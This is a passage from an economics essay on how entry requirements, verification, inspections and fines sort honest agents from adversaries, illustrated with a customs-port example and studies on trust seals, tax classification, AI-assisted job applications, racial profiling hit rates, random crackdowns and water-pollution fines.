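Reversed sorting appears to have happened with website certificates. TRUSTe sold a seal that websites could display to reassure visitors about privacy. Edelman argues in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* that such certifiers did little to verify whether a site deserved trust. He used safety ratings from a separate service, SiteAdvisor, to compare TRUSTe's customers with other popular websites. In *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness*, he reports that 5.4 per cent of certified sites were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5 per cent of the others. An untrustworthy site was thus a little over twice as likely as a trustworthy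 one to hold the seal.

The difference remained when Edelman compared only complex commercial sites, so it does not arise simply because such sites are more likely to seek certification. He contrasted TRUSTe with BBBOnline, a competitor with somewhat stricter requirements. Edelman disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

TRUSTe (2006) disputed the conclusion on the grounds that 12 per cent of applicants failed to earn certification and that every certified site had to make changes first. Neither fact shows that the process was harder for bad sites than for good ones. TRUSTe's standards also covered privacy rather than general safety, so some certified sites could have met them and still received a poor rating. Even so, a visitor who took the seal as evidence that a site was safe would have been misled.

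### Why waiting and paperwork often fail

Economists often defend queues and forms, the most familiar kinds of friction, as a way to sort people. Zeckhauser (2021), in *Strategic Sorting*, explains that ordeals in health care, most commonly waiting, are meant to direct scarce resources to the patients who value them most, on the assumption that these patients will put up with more. A customs office has the opposite aim, because the importer most willing to queue for light inspection may be the one with contraband in its containers.

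Tokarski (2025), in *Screening with Tolls and Damages*, distinguishes burdens by whether they affect the benefit. The burden of a *toll*, such as a fee, a queue or a form, doesn't depend on how much an applicant values the benefit. A *damage*, such as a delay or a restriction on use, reduces the benefit, so applicants who value the benefit more lose more. For example, having to arrive at a clinic at dawn to get an appointment is a toll, while having to wait a month for treatment is a damage, which is worse for a patient with an untreated injury than for one who needs a routine check-up.

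If tolls burden honest importers and smugglers equally, the cost ratio is 1. In the example, the highest toll that untempted importers will accept keeps out only one of the 20 adversaries. The true ratio may be below 1 if professional smugglers are better at filling in forms than small firms.

Tokarski proves that, when there is only one kind of good to allocate, a designer who cares about applicants' welfare should never use damages. Damages hurt the people who value the good most, and a toll could exclude the same applicants with less harm to the others. This argument is much weaker when those who value the good most are adversaries, because the office does not want to protect their gains.

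Damaging the fast lane would not help if it reduced the lane's value by the same proportion for everyone. If the lane became half as useful, it would be worth 15 to an untempted importer and 52.5 to the most tempted adversary, and the ratio would still be 3.5. The restriction has to reduce the gain from smuggling in particular. Suppose the fast lane accepts only small consignments, on which no importer can gain more than 20 by smuggling. It is then worth at most 45 to an adversary, and a cost ratio of 1.5 is enough to separate the two groups. Honest importers whose consignments are already small lose nothing.

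An ordeal can also sort people in the right direction and still not be worth using. Yang (2026), in *Screening Frontiers*, considers a government that can combine ordeals with taxes and transfers. He finds that an ordeal cannot help if it is easier for people of higher ability, who need less support, or if it makes take-up less responsive to a small tax cut. An ordeal wastes the time and effort of those who complete it, so it has to improve screening to compensate. A regulator that could charge for access to a fast lane should likewise compare any proposed ordeal with a change in the charge.

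### What makes friction cost adversaries more

A background check can separate smugglers from innocent travellers by making it riskier for smugglers to apply, since the check may expose their records. ASIS's *RAND Trusted Traveler Program Should Result in Security Benefits* (2011) describes a model of this for airports, where vetted passengers would go through lighter security. The programme has to deter terrorists from applying while offering innocent travellers enough to justify the fee and the time. According to the article, the major variable is the effectiveness of the background check.

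In the port example, suppose that applying costs every importer 15, that honest importers always pass the check, and that anyone who fails goes back to the standard lane with no further penalty. The most tempted adversary then pays 15 for a chance to gain 105, so the check has to catch at least 86 per cent of such applicants to deter it. If failing also costs the adversary 100, perhaps because the check uncovers an old offence, catching 44 per cent is enough. The consequences of failing can therefore matter as much as the accuracy of the check.

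Disclosure works differently, because the information an importer hands over can make later evasion harder. Suppose importers in the fast lane open their accounts to the office, and cross-checks and inspections together catch half of all violations there. The expected fine for a violation rises from 5 to 50. The most tempted adversary can then gain only 30 from breaking the rule in the fast lane, down from 75, so the lane is worth 60 to it and the required cost ratio falls to 2.

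The office could also require a bond, a deposit that an importer forfeits if the office catches it breaking the rule. An honest importer gets the bond back but cannot use the money in the meantime. If the office inspects only 5 per cent of importers, the bond would have to be 1,500 to cancel the most tempted adversary's gain of 75. If tying up money for the period costs more than 2 per cent, this bond costs an honest importer more than the 30 it gains from the fast lane. If the office caught half of all violations, a bond of 60 would be enough. Bonds are therefore much more practical where detection is good.

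A large enough bond also makes it less important to keep adversaries out of the fast lane. An adversary that posts the bond and enters has no reason to break the rule there, so the bond changes its conduct even if the office never learns its type.

### Evidence that agents can withhold but not forge

Some requirements are easy for one type to meet and impossible for the other. Bull and Watson (2002), in *Hard Evidence and Mechanism Design*, give the example of an archaeologist who may have found a rare coin. If she has found it, she can show it or hide it, but she cannot show a coin she doesn't have. Here, *c* is close to zero for those who have the evidence and effectively infinite for those who do not. An adversary without the evidence cannot enter the fast lane, however much it would gain from doing so.

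Green and Laffont (1986), in *Partially Verifiable Information and Mechanism Design*, began the formal study of such cases. In the standard theory, an agent can claim to be any type, but in their model the claims open to an agent depend on its true type, so some lies are impossible. They identified when a principal loses nothing by considering only schemes where agents report their types truthfully.

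This requires the *nested range condition*. If an importer can pass for a second type, and the second type can pass for a third, the importer must also be able to pass for the third. According to Bull and Watson, an equivalent condition holds whenever people are free to present any combination of the documents they have. A firm with ten years of audited accounts can withhold the first five and pass for a firm that has only the last five, but the second firm cannot produce the missing years. *Project selection with partially verifiable information* (2020) studies similar evidence, which prevents agents from overselling what they have, and suggests that this may explain why principals often use a simple cutoff.

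*Probabilistic verification in mechanism design* (Ball and Kattwinkel, 2025) adapts an example from Green and Laffont that shows what can happen when the condition fails. Suppose that firm A can pass for B, B can pass for C, and C can pass for A, but no firm can pass for any other. A principal wants to admit only A and B. If it accepts anyone who can pass for either of them, C gets in by passing for A. It has to require every applicant to pass for B, which only A and B can do. This admits the right firms, although A gets in by presenting itself as B. The principal therefore has to choose its test according to whom it wants to exclude, and asking each firm to prove its own type may not be enough.

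Most real checks are imperfect, so Ball and Kattwinkel let each type pass a test with some probability. Suppose 90 per cent of honest importers and 20 per cent of smugglers pass an interview, while 72 and 40 per cent pass a questionnaire. If the office admitted a random four-fifths of those who pass the interview, it would admit 72 per cent of honest importers, the same as with the questionnaire, but only 16 per cent of smugglers. In Ball and Kattwinkel's terms, the interview is more discerning for the honest type. They prove that a principal can achieve anything with the more discerning test that it could achieve by giving that type the less discerning one.

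They also assume that anyone can fail a test on purpose, for example by leaving a question blank or withholding a document. A principal can therefore reward people for passing, but cannot reserve a benefit for those who fail. If a customs office offered free advice and lighter fines to importers with poor results, well-run importers could give poor answers to qualify.

Evidence of this kind is better at showing that something exists than that it does not. An importer can prove with a receipt that it paid duty on a shipment, but it cannot prove with receipts that it has never smuggled, because a smuggler can present genuine receipts and withhold a second set of books. This is a reason to require continuous access to an importer's systems instead of documents that the importer selects, although access does not reveal transactions that the importer never records. An honest newcomer may have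 nothing to show and so look the same as an adversary that is hiding its records.

### When agents manipulate the data used for targeting

Many authorities decide how closely to check people based on information those people supply, rather than offering explicit lanes. A smuggler who declares goods under a low-risk category has in effect chosen the fast lane, and if nobody verifies the category, that lane has no entry requirement.

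*Optimal Hybrid Tax Enforcement* (Hämäläinen, Ferraz and Castillo Ramos, 2026) studies this problem in corporate taxation. A firm reports its profit and classification data, such as whether an activity counts as research. The authority can audit the profit, which is expensive, or verify the classification, which is cheaper. If it finds a false classification, it then audits the profit. Firms know the audit policy before they report.

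Suppose the authority audits profit reports below 100 from ordinary firms but only those below 40 from research firms. An ordinary firm that earns 150 will report 100, the lowest figure that avoids an audit. If the authority does not check classifications, the firm can do better by claiming to be a research firm and reporting 40. The authority therefore has to verify the classification of self-declared research firms that report between 40 and 100.

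In general, the authority has to make every report below the highest audit cutoff subject to one kind of check or the other. Hämäläinen and colleagues call this cutoff the verification frontier. If the penalty is twice the evaded tax, checking half of these reports is enough. But every genuine research firm that earns more than 40 will also report 40, so the authority has to check the classification of half of these firms, including those that earn far more than 100. Treating one class leniently therefore requires the authority to pay to confirm who belongs to it.

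In a calibrated illustration, the authors compare the *tax gap*, the difference between tax owed and tax paid, under four policies:

| Use of classification data | Tax gap |
|---|---|
| Ignore the data | 0.151 |
| Use the data, with every firm truthful | 0.140 |
| Use the data and verify them optimally | 0.148 |
| Use the data without verifying them | 0.186 |

If the tax authority uses unverified data, the tax gap is nearly a quarter larger than if it ignores the data, because firms crowd into the class it treats most leniently. With optimal verification, the data still help, but strategic reporting removes about 67 per cent of the benefit that truthful data would bring, even though verifying a classification costs only 3 per cent as much as a profit audit in the calibration. The best policy also gives two of the three classes the same audit cutoff, so the authority pools some firms that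 it could have treated differently if all had been truthful.

The model assumes that audits always detect false reports, so its exact percentages should not be applied to real tax authorities, although the ranking is more general. Hämäläinen and colleagues also construct a case in which truthful data would cut the tax gap from 0.32 to 0.095, but the data are worthless in practice because the authority cannot afford to verify them.

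Their model suggests that if many firms relabel their activities to fit a lenient class, the authority is probably verifying too little, since adequate verification would remove the gain from relabeling. Reported profits will cluster at the audit cutoffs even when verification works, because the authority chooses not to audit above them.

### When AI makes a signal cheaper to imitate

A requirement can also stop sorting agents when technology changes how hard it is for each type to meet. *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* (Vaccari, 2026) models people who try to prove their ability through written work, such as a job application, when the reader cannot tell whether they used AI. In the model, AI reduces the effort for both stronger and weaker applicants, but it helps the weaker ones more.

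The following figures satisfy Vaccari's assumptions. Suppose any applicant gains 25 from being recognised as strong instead of weak, and a page written by hand costs a weak applicant 5 and a strong one 3. Strong applicants can then prove themselves with five pages, which cost them 15 but would cost a weak applicant 25, the whole gain. Now suppose an AI subscription costs 7, plus 0.5 a page, and editing each page costs a weak applicant another 1 and a strong one another 0.5. A weak applicant can now produce twelve pages for 25, so strong applicants need twelve pages to stand out. Even if they use AI too, their total cost rises from 15 to 19, because the extra pages outweigh the lower cost per page.

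AI can also sustain pooling that would otherwise have collapsed. Suppose that four-fifths of applicants are strong and that everyone submits two pages. This costs weak applicants 10, the point at which a subscription is just worthwhile, and costs strong applicants, who write by hand, 6. A third page would cost a weak applicant with a subscription only 1.5 but a strong applicant 3, so it would not be convincing evidence of strength. The difference in total cost between the two types stays at or below its two-page level until the application is more than eight pages long. Reaching that length would cost a strong applicant another 9, while being recognised as strong instead of average would be worth only 5, so strong applicants stay in the pool.

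This pool survives the test Vaccari applies, which is stronger than the intuitive criterion that always broke up pools in Spence's market. For other prices and proportions, the outcome is partial separation. Vaccari cites two 2025 studies, by Galdin and Silbert and by Cui and colleagues, which found that written applications have become less informative. Cui and colleagues also found that employers were relying more on applicants' work histories.

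The same reasoning applies to a customs office that asks for a written compliance plan. Before AI, inventing a consistent account of nonexistent controls might have cost a smuggler five times as much per page as an honest description cost an honest firm. If AI reduces that ratio from five to two, the separating window in the port example disappears, and requiring a longer plan will drive out honest importers before it deters the last smugglers.

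Vaccari's remedy is to use kinds of evidence that AI cannot easily produce, such as a supervised work trial. For a customs office, the equivalent might be an unannounced warehouse visit. If such a trial can be made demanding enough that weak applicants gain nothing by imitating strong ones, it separates the two groups without any written work. A more limited trial may eliminate full pooling but still leave some weak applicants imitating strong ones.

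In Vaccari's model, raising the minimum capacity for hard evidence can leave the reader knowing less about applicants. The company that sells the AI may respond by changing its product and prices, so that it stops serving strong applicants who separate themselves and starts serving weak ones who pool with the strong ones.

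## Does separating the types raise aggregate compliance?

Separating the types raises aggregate compliance only if the office then moves inspections from one type to the other and the agents who face more inspections respond more strongly than those who face fewer. If they respond less strongly, compliance can fall even when the sorting is perfect.

### The marginal-response rule

Write *s* for a type's share of the population, *p* for the rate at which the office inspects it, and *C*(*p*) for the share of that type that complies at that rate. As before, *t* marks the trusted type and *a* the adversarial type. In a population of *N* importers, aggregate compliance is

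*N* [*s*ₜ*C*ₜ(*p*ₜ) + *s*ₐ*C*ₐ(*p*ₐ)]

and an office with *B* inspections has to choose rates that satisfy

*N* [*s*ₜ*p*ₜ + *s*ₐ*p*ₐ] = *B*

Suppose the office takes one inspection away from the trusted importers and uses it on the adversarial ones. There are *Ns*ₐ adversaries, so the inspection rate for each rises by 1/(*Ns*ₐ), and the share of them who comply rises by that amount times the slope of *C*ₐ. Multiplying by the number of adversaries gives the number of new compliers. The two *Ns*ₐ terms cancel, which leaves only the slope, *C*ₐ′(*p*ₐ). By the same reasoning, the office loses *C*ₜ′(*p*ₜ) compliers among the trusted importers. The move therefore raises aggregate compliance only if

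*C*ₐ′(*p*ₐ) > *C*ₜ′(*p*ₜ)

This rule depends on how many members of each group are close to the margin, where the gain from a violation about equals the expected fine, and not on the group's size or general level of honesty. At any inspection rate, an importer with nothing to gain will comply and one that stands to gain more than the fine won't, so moving inspections to or from either doesn't change compliance.

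### Working through the two-lane port

The port described above has 80 trusted importers, 20 adversarial ones, 20 inspections per period and a fine of 100. The adversaries' gains from breaking the rule are spread evenly from 0 to 80. Raising their inspection rate by 10 percentage points adds 10 to the expected fine, which deters another eighth of them. That takes 2 inspections and adds 2.5 compliers, or 1.25 per inspection. Only 8 of the trusted importers gain anything from breaking the rule, and they gain at most 20. Raising the inspection rate for the trusted group by 10 points would take 8 inspections and add 4 compliers, or 0.5 per inspection. Raising it above 20 per cent would add none, because every trusted importer would already be complying.

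With a single lane, the office inspects all importers at a rate of 20 per cent. All 80 trusted importers comply, as do the 5 adversaries who gain less than 20, for a total of 85. Full separation moves 12 inspections from the trusted importers to the adversaries. As a result, 6 trusted importers stop complying and 15 more adversaries start, so the total rises to 94.

Now suppose that all 80 trusted importers would gain a little from breaking the rules, with gains spread evenly between 0 and 20. The single lane still produces 85 compliers, because an expected fine of 20 is just enough to deter every trusted importer. But each inspection of a trusted importer now adds 5 compliers, so moving the same 12 inspections to the other importers loses 60 compliers and gains only 15, which lowers the total to 40. In this population, the office could not improve on the single lane even if it could see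 every importer's type.

| Trusted importers' gains | Arrangement | Trusted compliers | Adversarial compliers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 72 gain nothing, 8 gain up to 20 | Single lane | 80 | 5 | 85 |
| 72 gain nothing, 8 gain up to 20 | Full separation | 74 | 20 | 94 |
| 72 gain nothing, 8 gain up to 20 | Everyone in the fast lane | 74 | 1 | 75 |
| All 80 gain up to 20 | Single lane | 80 | 5 | 85 |
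| All 80 gain up to 20 | Full separation | 20 | 20 | 40 |

Separation also fails to raise compliance if the adversaries cannot be deterred. If each of them gained 150 from breaking the rule, none would comply even if they knew they would be inspected. In the original population, full separation would then reduce total compliance from 80 to 74, because the office would have moved inspections from importers who respond a little to importers who do not respond at all. The office might still want to separate them for another reason, such as seizing more contraband.

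The gain from sorting also depends on the inspection budget. Perfectly sorting the original population would raise compliance from 78.5 to 84.5 with 10 inspections, and from 88 to 100 with 32. With 80 inspections, a single lane deters everyone, so sorting adds nothing. Separation is therefore most useful to an office that has enough inspectors to deter most adversaries once it knows who they are, but not enough to inspect everyone at that rate.

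### When adversaries get into the fast lane

These totals hold only if the entry requirement keeps every adversary out. An adversary that stands to gain more than 5 will comply in the standard lane but break the rule in the fast lane, so each one that enters the fast lane reduces the total by one. If more than 9 enter, the two lanes produce fewer compliers than the single lane. If the entry requirement is 30 units and each unit costs adversaries only twice what it costs trusted importers, about 11 enter, which leaves about 83 compliers.

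If all 20 adversaries enter the fast lane and the announced rates stand, about 75 importers comply, 10 fewer than if the office had never created the lanes. The office then uses only 5 of its 20 inspections, because it inspects 5 per cent of the 100 importers. If it used all 20 on the fast lane, the rate would return to 20 per cent and compliance to 85, but every importer would have met the entry requirement without being inspected any less. An office therefore takes a considerable risk if it promises light inspection without keeping the right to increase it, because its screening may fail.

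### What honest importers pay for the gain

If each unit of a requirement costs a trusted importer 1 and an adversary 5, the smallest requirement that separates the types in the port is 21 units. Meeting it costs a trusted importer 21, and expected inspection costs add 2, for a total of 23. In the single lane, a trusted importer's expected cost is only 8, because it has a one-in-five chance of an inspection that costs 40. Separation therefore raises the combined expected cost for the 80 trusted importers by 1,200, or about 133 for each of the 9 additional compliers.

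The office could also reach 94 compliers without separating anyone, by inspecting all importers at a rate of 56 per cent. That would cost a trusted importer 22.4, almost the same as the fast lane. In this example, separation saves the office 36 inspections. Honest importers are better off with the fast lane only if the alternative is much heavier inspection for everyone, or if the office can find an entry requirement that costs them less.

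### Finding violations and preventing them

Police officers who search cars must also choose where to direct their checks, but they sort motorists by visible traits instead of offering them lanes. *Racial Bias in Motor Vehicle Searches* (Knowles, Persico and Todd, 2001) proposes a test of whether officers who search African American motorists more often do so out of prejudice or to find more drugs.

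In their model, officers want to find as many offenders as they can, net of the cost of searching, and motorists consider the risk of a search when they decide whether to carry drugs. Suppose one group of motorists stands to gain more from carrying drugs and so carries them more often. Officers search that group more, which deters some of its members, until the *hit rate*, the share of searches that find something, is the same for both groups. The first group still has the higher search rate. If officers were prejudiced against a group, they would search its members even when the chance of success was lower, so its hit rate would be lower.

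Knowles and colleagues applied this test to nearly 1,600 searches on Interstate 95 in Maryland between 1995 and 1999. About 63 per cent of the motorists searched were African American, compared with 18 per cent of motorists on the road, according to a study commissioned by the Maryland branch of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU). Officers found drugs in 34 per cent of searches of African American motorists and 32 per cent of searches of white motorists, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The hit rate for Hispanic motorists was 11 per cent, which in the model points to prejudice against them, but the sample included only 97 searches of Hispanic motorists. ACLU lawyers had cited similar hit rates for black and white motorists as evidence against the police, arguing that officers did not need the racial imbalance in searches to find drugs.

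In a later paper with the same main title, Dharmapala challenged the test by accounting for the many potential offenders whom police never observe, and found that the Maryland data were consistent with either prejudice against African American men or no prejudice. Persico and Todd, in *Using Hit Rate Tests to Test for Racial Bias in Law Enforcement*, extended the test to officers who differ in their prejudices and to drivers who can change some of their traits to avoid a search.

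Even if the test correctly identifies officers' motives, it does not show whether their searches reduce crime. For example, suppose customs officers at the port where all 80 trusted importers are slightly tempted can recognise the two types and, like the police in the model, move inspections to whichever type has the higher hit rate. Starting from a single lane, they find that three-quarters of inspected adversaries have broken the rule and no trusted importers have, so they begin to inspect adversaries more. They stop shifting inspections when they are inspecting half of the adversaries and one in eight of the trusted importers, because 37.5 per cent of each type is then breaking the rule.

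The officers now find 7.5 violations per period instead of 3, but total violations have risen from 15 to 37.5, and undetected violations from 12 to 30. Each inspection they moved became more likely to find a violation but now prevents fewer of them. The hit rate measures how many members of a group are breaking the rule, whereas deterrence depends on how many would start or stop breaking it if the inspection rate changed.

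*Racial Profiling, Fairness, and Effectiveness of Policing* (Persico, 2002) derives exact conditions under which making the police treat two groups more equally reduces total crime. People in the model weigh crime against what they could earn legally, so the conditions depend on how legal earnings are distributed in each group. Persico compares the earnings of people at the same percentile of the two distributions. A small change in policing affects more people when earnings are tightly bunched around the level at which crime and legal work are equally attractive than when they are widely spread. More equal treatment reduces crime when it moves police attention towards the group with more people near that level.

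Knowles and colleagues changed their account of this trade-off as they revised their paper. In the August 1999 draft, making officers search both races at the same rate left the overall level of drug carrying unchanged but required more searches. By December, they had found that in some circumstances there was no trade-off and colour-blind searching could be more effective. Overlawyered's *Racial Profiling* (2004), a blog post by a co-author of the economist Michael Alexeev, argues that comparing hit rates provides essentially no information about whether profiling is efficient.

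The clearance rate, the share of crimes that police solve, can mislead in the same way. *How Policing Incentives Affect Crime, Measurement, and Justice* identifies changes in police incentives that would raise both the clearance rate and crime. A customs office that judged its lanes by the violations it found in each could likewise mistake a fall in deterrence for better targeting.

### The elasticity objection

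The legal scholar Bernard Harcourt centred his case against profiling on a version of this argument, most fully in *Against Prediction* (2007). If police target a group that responds less to policing than everyone else does, total crime can rise, because people outside the group face fewer checks and commit more extra offences than the targeting prevents. Harcourt thought this a real possibility, since some people may offend more because they have fewer legal alternatives, and they may also find it harder to stop.

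He framed the argument in terms of *elasticity*, the percentage by which offending falls when the rate of checks rises by 1 per cent. One reply is that a group with more offenders also has more offences to prevent. Suppose police check two groups equally often, and 20 per cent of one group and 5 per cent of the other offend. If the two groups have the same elasticity, moving a check from the low-offending group to the high-offending group prevents four times as many offences as it permits. Starting from equal rates of checks, profiling backfires only if the high-offending group's elasticity is less than a quarter of the other's.

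This reply weakens as targeting continues. When the customs officers in the last example equalise the hit rates, both types of importer have an elasticity of about 1.7. But the officers inspect adversaries four times as often, so raising the adversaries' inspection rate by 1 per cent takes four times as many inspections per importer for the same reduction in offending. Moving one inspection back to the trusted importers would add 5 compliers among them and lose 1.25 among the adversaries. Targeting can therefore raise compliance at first and lower it later, even when both types have the same elasticity.

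Another reply is that checks do more than deter. A search can remove drugs or a weapon from the road, and an arrest can prevent someone from offending again. These benefits favour searching where the hit rate is high, and a principal that values them may reasonably accept some loss of deterrence. The dispute about compliance remains, however, because compliance depends on how each group responds to checks, and an office that knows only which group breaks the rule more often does not know this.

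### Concentrating checks on an arbitrary group

A principal can sometimes increase compliance by treating people differently even when it has learned nothing about their types. Eeckhout, Persico and Todd (2010) give an example in *A Theory of Optimal Random Crackdowns*. Of 100 citizens, 50 obey the law whatever the police do, and the other 50 will offend unless they are sure of being caught. The police can check 50 people. If they choose at random, each citizen has a one in two chance of being caught, which deters nobody, so 50 people commit crimes. Now suppose half the citizens have brown eyes and half have blue, and eye colour is unrelated to criminality. If the police announce that they will check every brown-eyed citizen and no blue-eyed one, only the 25 blue-eyed would-be offenders commit crimes.

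Concentrating inspections works here because inspecting at too low a rate has no effect. A customs office could be in the same position if all 20 of its adversaries gained exactly 60 from breaking the rule and its 80 trusted importers gained nothing. Inspecting everyone at 20 per cent would deter no adversary, so only the 80 trusted importers would comply. Inspecting a randomly chosen third of importers at 60 per cent would use the same 20 inspections and deter the adversaries in that third, raising the number who comply to about 87. Knowing the types would be better still, since 12 inspections would then deter all 20 adversaries.

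In the original port, a crackdown that inspected half of the importers at 40 per cent and ignored the rest would reduce compliance from 85 to 81. The first few inspections of any group there deter the most people, so the office does best to spread inspections evenly. Eeckhout and colleagues show that, in general, a crackdown can help only where further checks deter more people than earlier ones did. They also show that the police never need more than two inspection rates, and that as the police budget grows, the crackdown group should grow while both rates stay the same.

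An arbitrary crackdown works only if people know which group they are in and cannot change groups. A secret crackdown cannot deter anyone in particular, and if importers could choose between a port with heavy inspection and one with none, the adversaries would all choose the port with none. Crackdowns therefore depend on assigning people to groups, unlike a lane system, which relies on letting them choose.

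In *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, Lazear (2006) used the deterrence of speeding to analyse school exams. He concluded that incentives should be concentrated when people find it costly to do what is wanted. If studying is hard for pupils, a small chance that each topic will come up may not get them to study any of the material, so the school should announce what the exam will cover. Eeckhout and colleagues note that Lazear's scheme leaves the rest of the material untested, and that it is generally better to keep some chance of a check everywhere.

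"A Theory of Optimal Random Crackdowns" tests its theory on speeding checks in the Belgian province of East Flanders between 2000 and 2003. Police there announced in advance that they would use radar on a given stretch of motorway during a given six-hour period, and they rotated the announcements fairly mechanically. On the A10 motorway, a driver's estimated chance of passing an active radar was about 20 per cent during an announced check and less than 1 per cent otherwise. Depending on the statistical model, announcements reduced speeding by 5 to 16 per cent on the A10, 8 to 19 per cent on the A14 and 2 to 9 per cent on a shorter road.

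When the police received a larger budget for tickets in 2002, they made many more announcements, but a driver's chance of being checked during each one stayed roughly the same, as the theory predicts. Speeding on other roads did not fall on days with announcements, which counts against the idea that announcements work simply by reminding drivers about radar. The evidence for the central claim is less direct. The police used essentially two levels of checking, too few to trace the full curve that the case for a crackdown depends on. Drivers did respond, but most of those who would have sped still did so when the risk of detection was more than twenty times higher.

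The Belgian police had plenty of radar time but could issue only a limited number of tickets. Checking a law-abiding driver used almost no resources, whereas each speeder they caught used up part of the ticket budget. The allocation of checks then depends on the resources needed for punishment as well as on how people respond.

### When punishment is the scarce resource

*Costly sanctions and the treatment of frequent violators in regulatory settings* (Shimshack and Ward, 2018) measures both influences for water pollution in the United States. Under the Clean Water Act, industrial plants report their own discharges, so regulators learn of most violations with little effort. Imposing a fine takes more effort, since it involves staff time, negotiation, possible appeals and political pressure. The question is whether a regulator trying to minimize violations should direct an additional dollar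 of fines at plants that violate often or at plants that rarely do.

Let *V* be a plant's rate of violation and *P* the expected fine for each violation. The *response effect* is the fall in *V* when *P* rises. The *sanction-cost effect* arises because the regulator pays for a threat only when it has to carry the threat out. If its costs are proportional to the fines it imposes, the cost of maintaining the threat is proportional to *P* × *V*. A threat of the same size is therefore much cheaper to maintain against a plant that seldom violates. The regulator's allocation is best when another dollar of fines prevents the same number of violations in each group.

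The data cover 1,001 large industrial plants in 29 states from 2000 to 2006. Shimshack and Ward counted a plant as a frequent violator if it had significant pollution violations in at least four months, and 215 plants did. These plants violated in about 13 per cent of months, compared with 0.4 per cent for the others. Their average fine per violation was $3,076, compared with $498 for the others.

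Regulators impose heavier fines on the plants that behave worst, so simply comparing fines with violations would be misleading. Shimshack and Ward instead used the fines that a state had recently imposed on other plants. *Regulator reputation, enforcement, and environmental compliance*, their 2005 paper, had already studied how a fine on one plant deters others by giving the regulator a reputation for toughness. In the later study, they first estimated how well fines on other plants in the previous twelve months predicted the fine for a new violation. They then used this relationship to predict each plant's expected fine in each month, and tested whether plants violated less when the predicted fine was higher.

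Both groups did. The table uses their estimates to show the effect that a $100 increase in the expected fine per violation would have per 1,000 plants in each group.

| Per 1,000 plants per month | Frequent violators | Infrequent violators |
|---|---|---|
| Violations at present | 131 | 4.1 |
| Violations prevented | 0.37 | 0.12 |
| Additional fines imposed | $11,920 | $351 |
| Additional fines per violation prevented | about $31,900 | about $3,000 |

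Frequent violators respond about three times as strongly to the extra $100, but the threat costs about 34 times as much to maintain against them. An additional dollar of fines therefore prevents more than ten times as many violations when the regulator directs it at infrequent violators. Shimshack and Ward report the same finding in the version they published in 2022.

The direction of the result is more certain than its size. Fines remained less cost-effective against frequent violators in more than 99 per cent of 5,000 resamples of the data. The method assumes that nothing else in a state, such as an economic boom, affected both recent fines and later violations. Controlling for unemployment, income and voting hardly changed the estimates. But allowing for fixed differences between states cut the estimated response of frequent violators by almost half, and allowing for fixed differences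 between plants left it statistically indistinguishable from zero. A weaker response would strengthen the conclusion, because fining frequent violators would then prevent even fewer violations.

The factor of ten also depends on how heavily regulators already fine each group. The statistical model assumes that the same percentage increase in fines has the same effect at any level, so another dollar deters less where fines are already high. Frequent violators face fines six times as high, which accounts for much of the difference. The estimate therefore describes the effect of one more dollar in fines under the policy of the time. Shimshack and Ward do not claim to have found the best pair of fines, and they explicitly decline to recommend equal or higher fines for infrequent violators. Fairness may also justify treating repeated violations more severely. Escalating penalties can also give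 a plant a reason to protect its record, an incentive this model leaves out.

A customs office cannot apply the finding directly, because it has no honest self-reports to rely on. An inspection costs the office the same whether or not the importer has broken the rule, so only the cost of fines falls when importers comply. In the original port, full separation reduces the expected number of fines from 3 per period to 0.3, which is a further advantage if fines are expensive to impose.

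The finding is more useful for deciding what a fast lane should offer. Shimshack and Ward mention a 2010 proposal from the US Department of Commerce's inspector general that the federal fisheries agency stop punishing first-time and infrequent violators altogether. Similar leniency for trusted importers would weaken deterrence in the fast lane, since some of them may be complying because of the threat of fines. It would also save the office very little, because maintaining that threat takes few resources when importers rarely break the rule. Lighter inspection, by contrast, frees up inspectors for the standard lane.

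## What does friction do to honest agents?

The port calculations so far assume that honest importers keep importing however heavily the office checks them, and that checks do not affect their goodwill. In practice, some may give up importing, and others may stay but do no more than the office can force them to.

### When agents can stay out

Most models of law enforcement give an agent two choices, to comply or to violate, so a higher expected penalty can only raise compliance. Dari-Mattiacci and Raskolnikov (2021), in *Unexpected Effects of Expected Sanctions*, add a third choice, staying out of the regulated activity, and let the authority make mistakes. In one of their examples, a landlord who never discriminates leaves the rental business for fear of being wrongly held liable.

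In the main example, the authority checks every agent but judges correctly three times in four, so one complier in four is wrongly penalized and one violator in four escapes the penalty. Complying takes effort *e*, which varies across agents from 0 to 1, with all values equally common. If the penalty is 1, a complier expects to lose *e* + 1/4 and a violator expects to lose 3/4, so the half of agents whose effort is below 1/2 comply. If the penalty is 2, a complier expects to lose *e* + 1/2 and a violator 3/2, so everyone complies.

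Now suppose that agents can stay out and get 0. Some gain 3/2 from taking part and the others gain only 1/2. The table shows what each can expect.

| Benefit from taking part | Penalty | Comply | Violate | Stay out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High (3/2) | 1 | 5/4 − *e* | 3/4 | 0 |
| Low (1/2) | 1 | 1/4 − *e* | −1/4 | 0 |
| High (3/2) | 2 | 1 − *e* | 0 | 0 |
| Low (1/2) | 2 | −*e* | −1 | 0 |

High-benefit agents take part at either penalty. Half of them comply when the penalty is 1, and all of them comply when it is 2. Low-benefit agents take part only if they will comply, because taking part and violating is never worthwhile for them. When the penalty is 1, the quarter of low-benefit agents with effort costs below 1/4 take part and comply. When it is 2, all low-benefit agents stay out.

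If *h* is the share of agents with the high benefit, the share of all agents who comply is *h*/2 + (1 − *h*)/4 at the lower penalty and *h* at the higher one. Doubling the penalty therefore reduces the number of compliers if *h* is less than 1/3. If 200 of 1,000 agents have the high benefit, doubling the penalty turns 100 violators into compliers but drives out 200 agents who were already complying. The number of compliers falls from 300 to 200, although the compliance rate rises from 75 to 100 per cent.

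The compliance rate can fall too. In a variant, Dari-Mattiacci and Raskolnikov lower the smaller benefit to 1/8, add a reward of 1/4 for agents whom the authority judges compliant, and raise the penalty from 1/2 to 1. If fewer than one agent in nine has the larger benefit, both the number of compliers and their share of participants fall, because so many compliers leave.

### Errors as a tax on compliance

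When the authority judges correctly with probability *q*, each extra unit of penalty costs a violator *q* and a complier 1 − *q*. High-benefit agents are choosing between complying and violating, so they respond to the difference, 2*q* − 1. Low-benefit agents are choosing between complying and staying out, so they respond only to the 1 − *q* that complying now costs them. A small increase in the penalty therefore reduces the number of compliers if

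*h*(2*q* − 1) < (1 − *h*)(1 − *q*)

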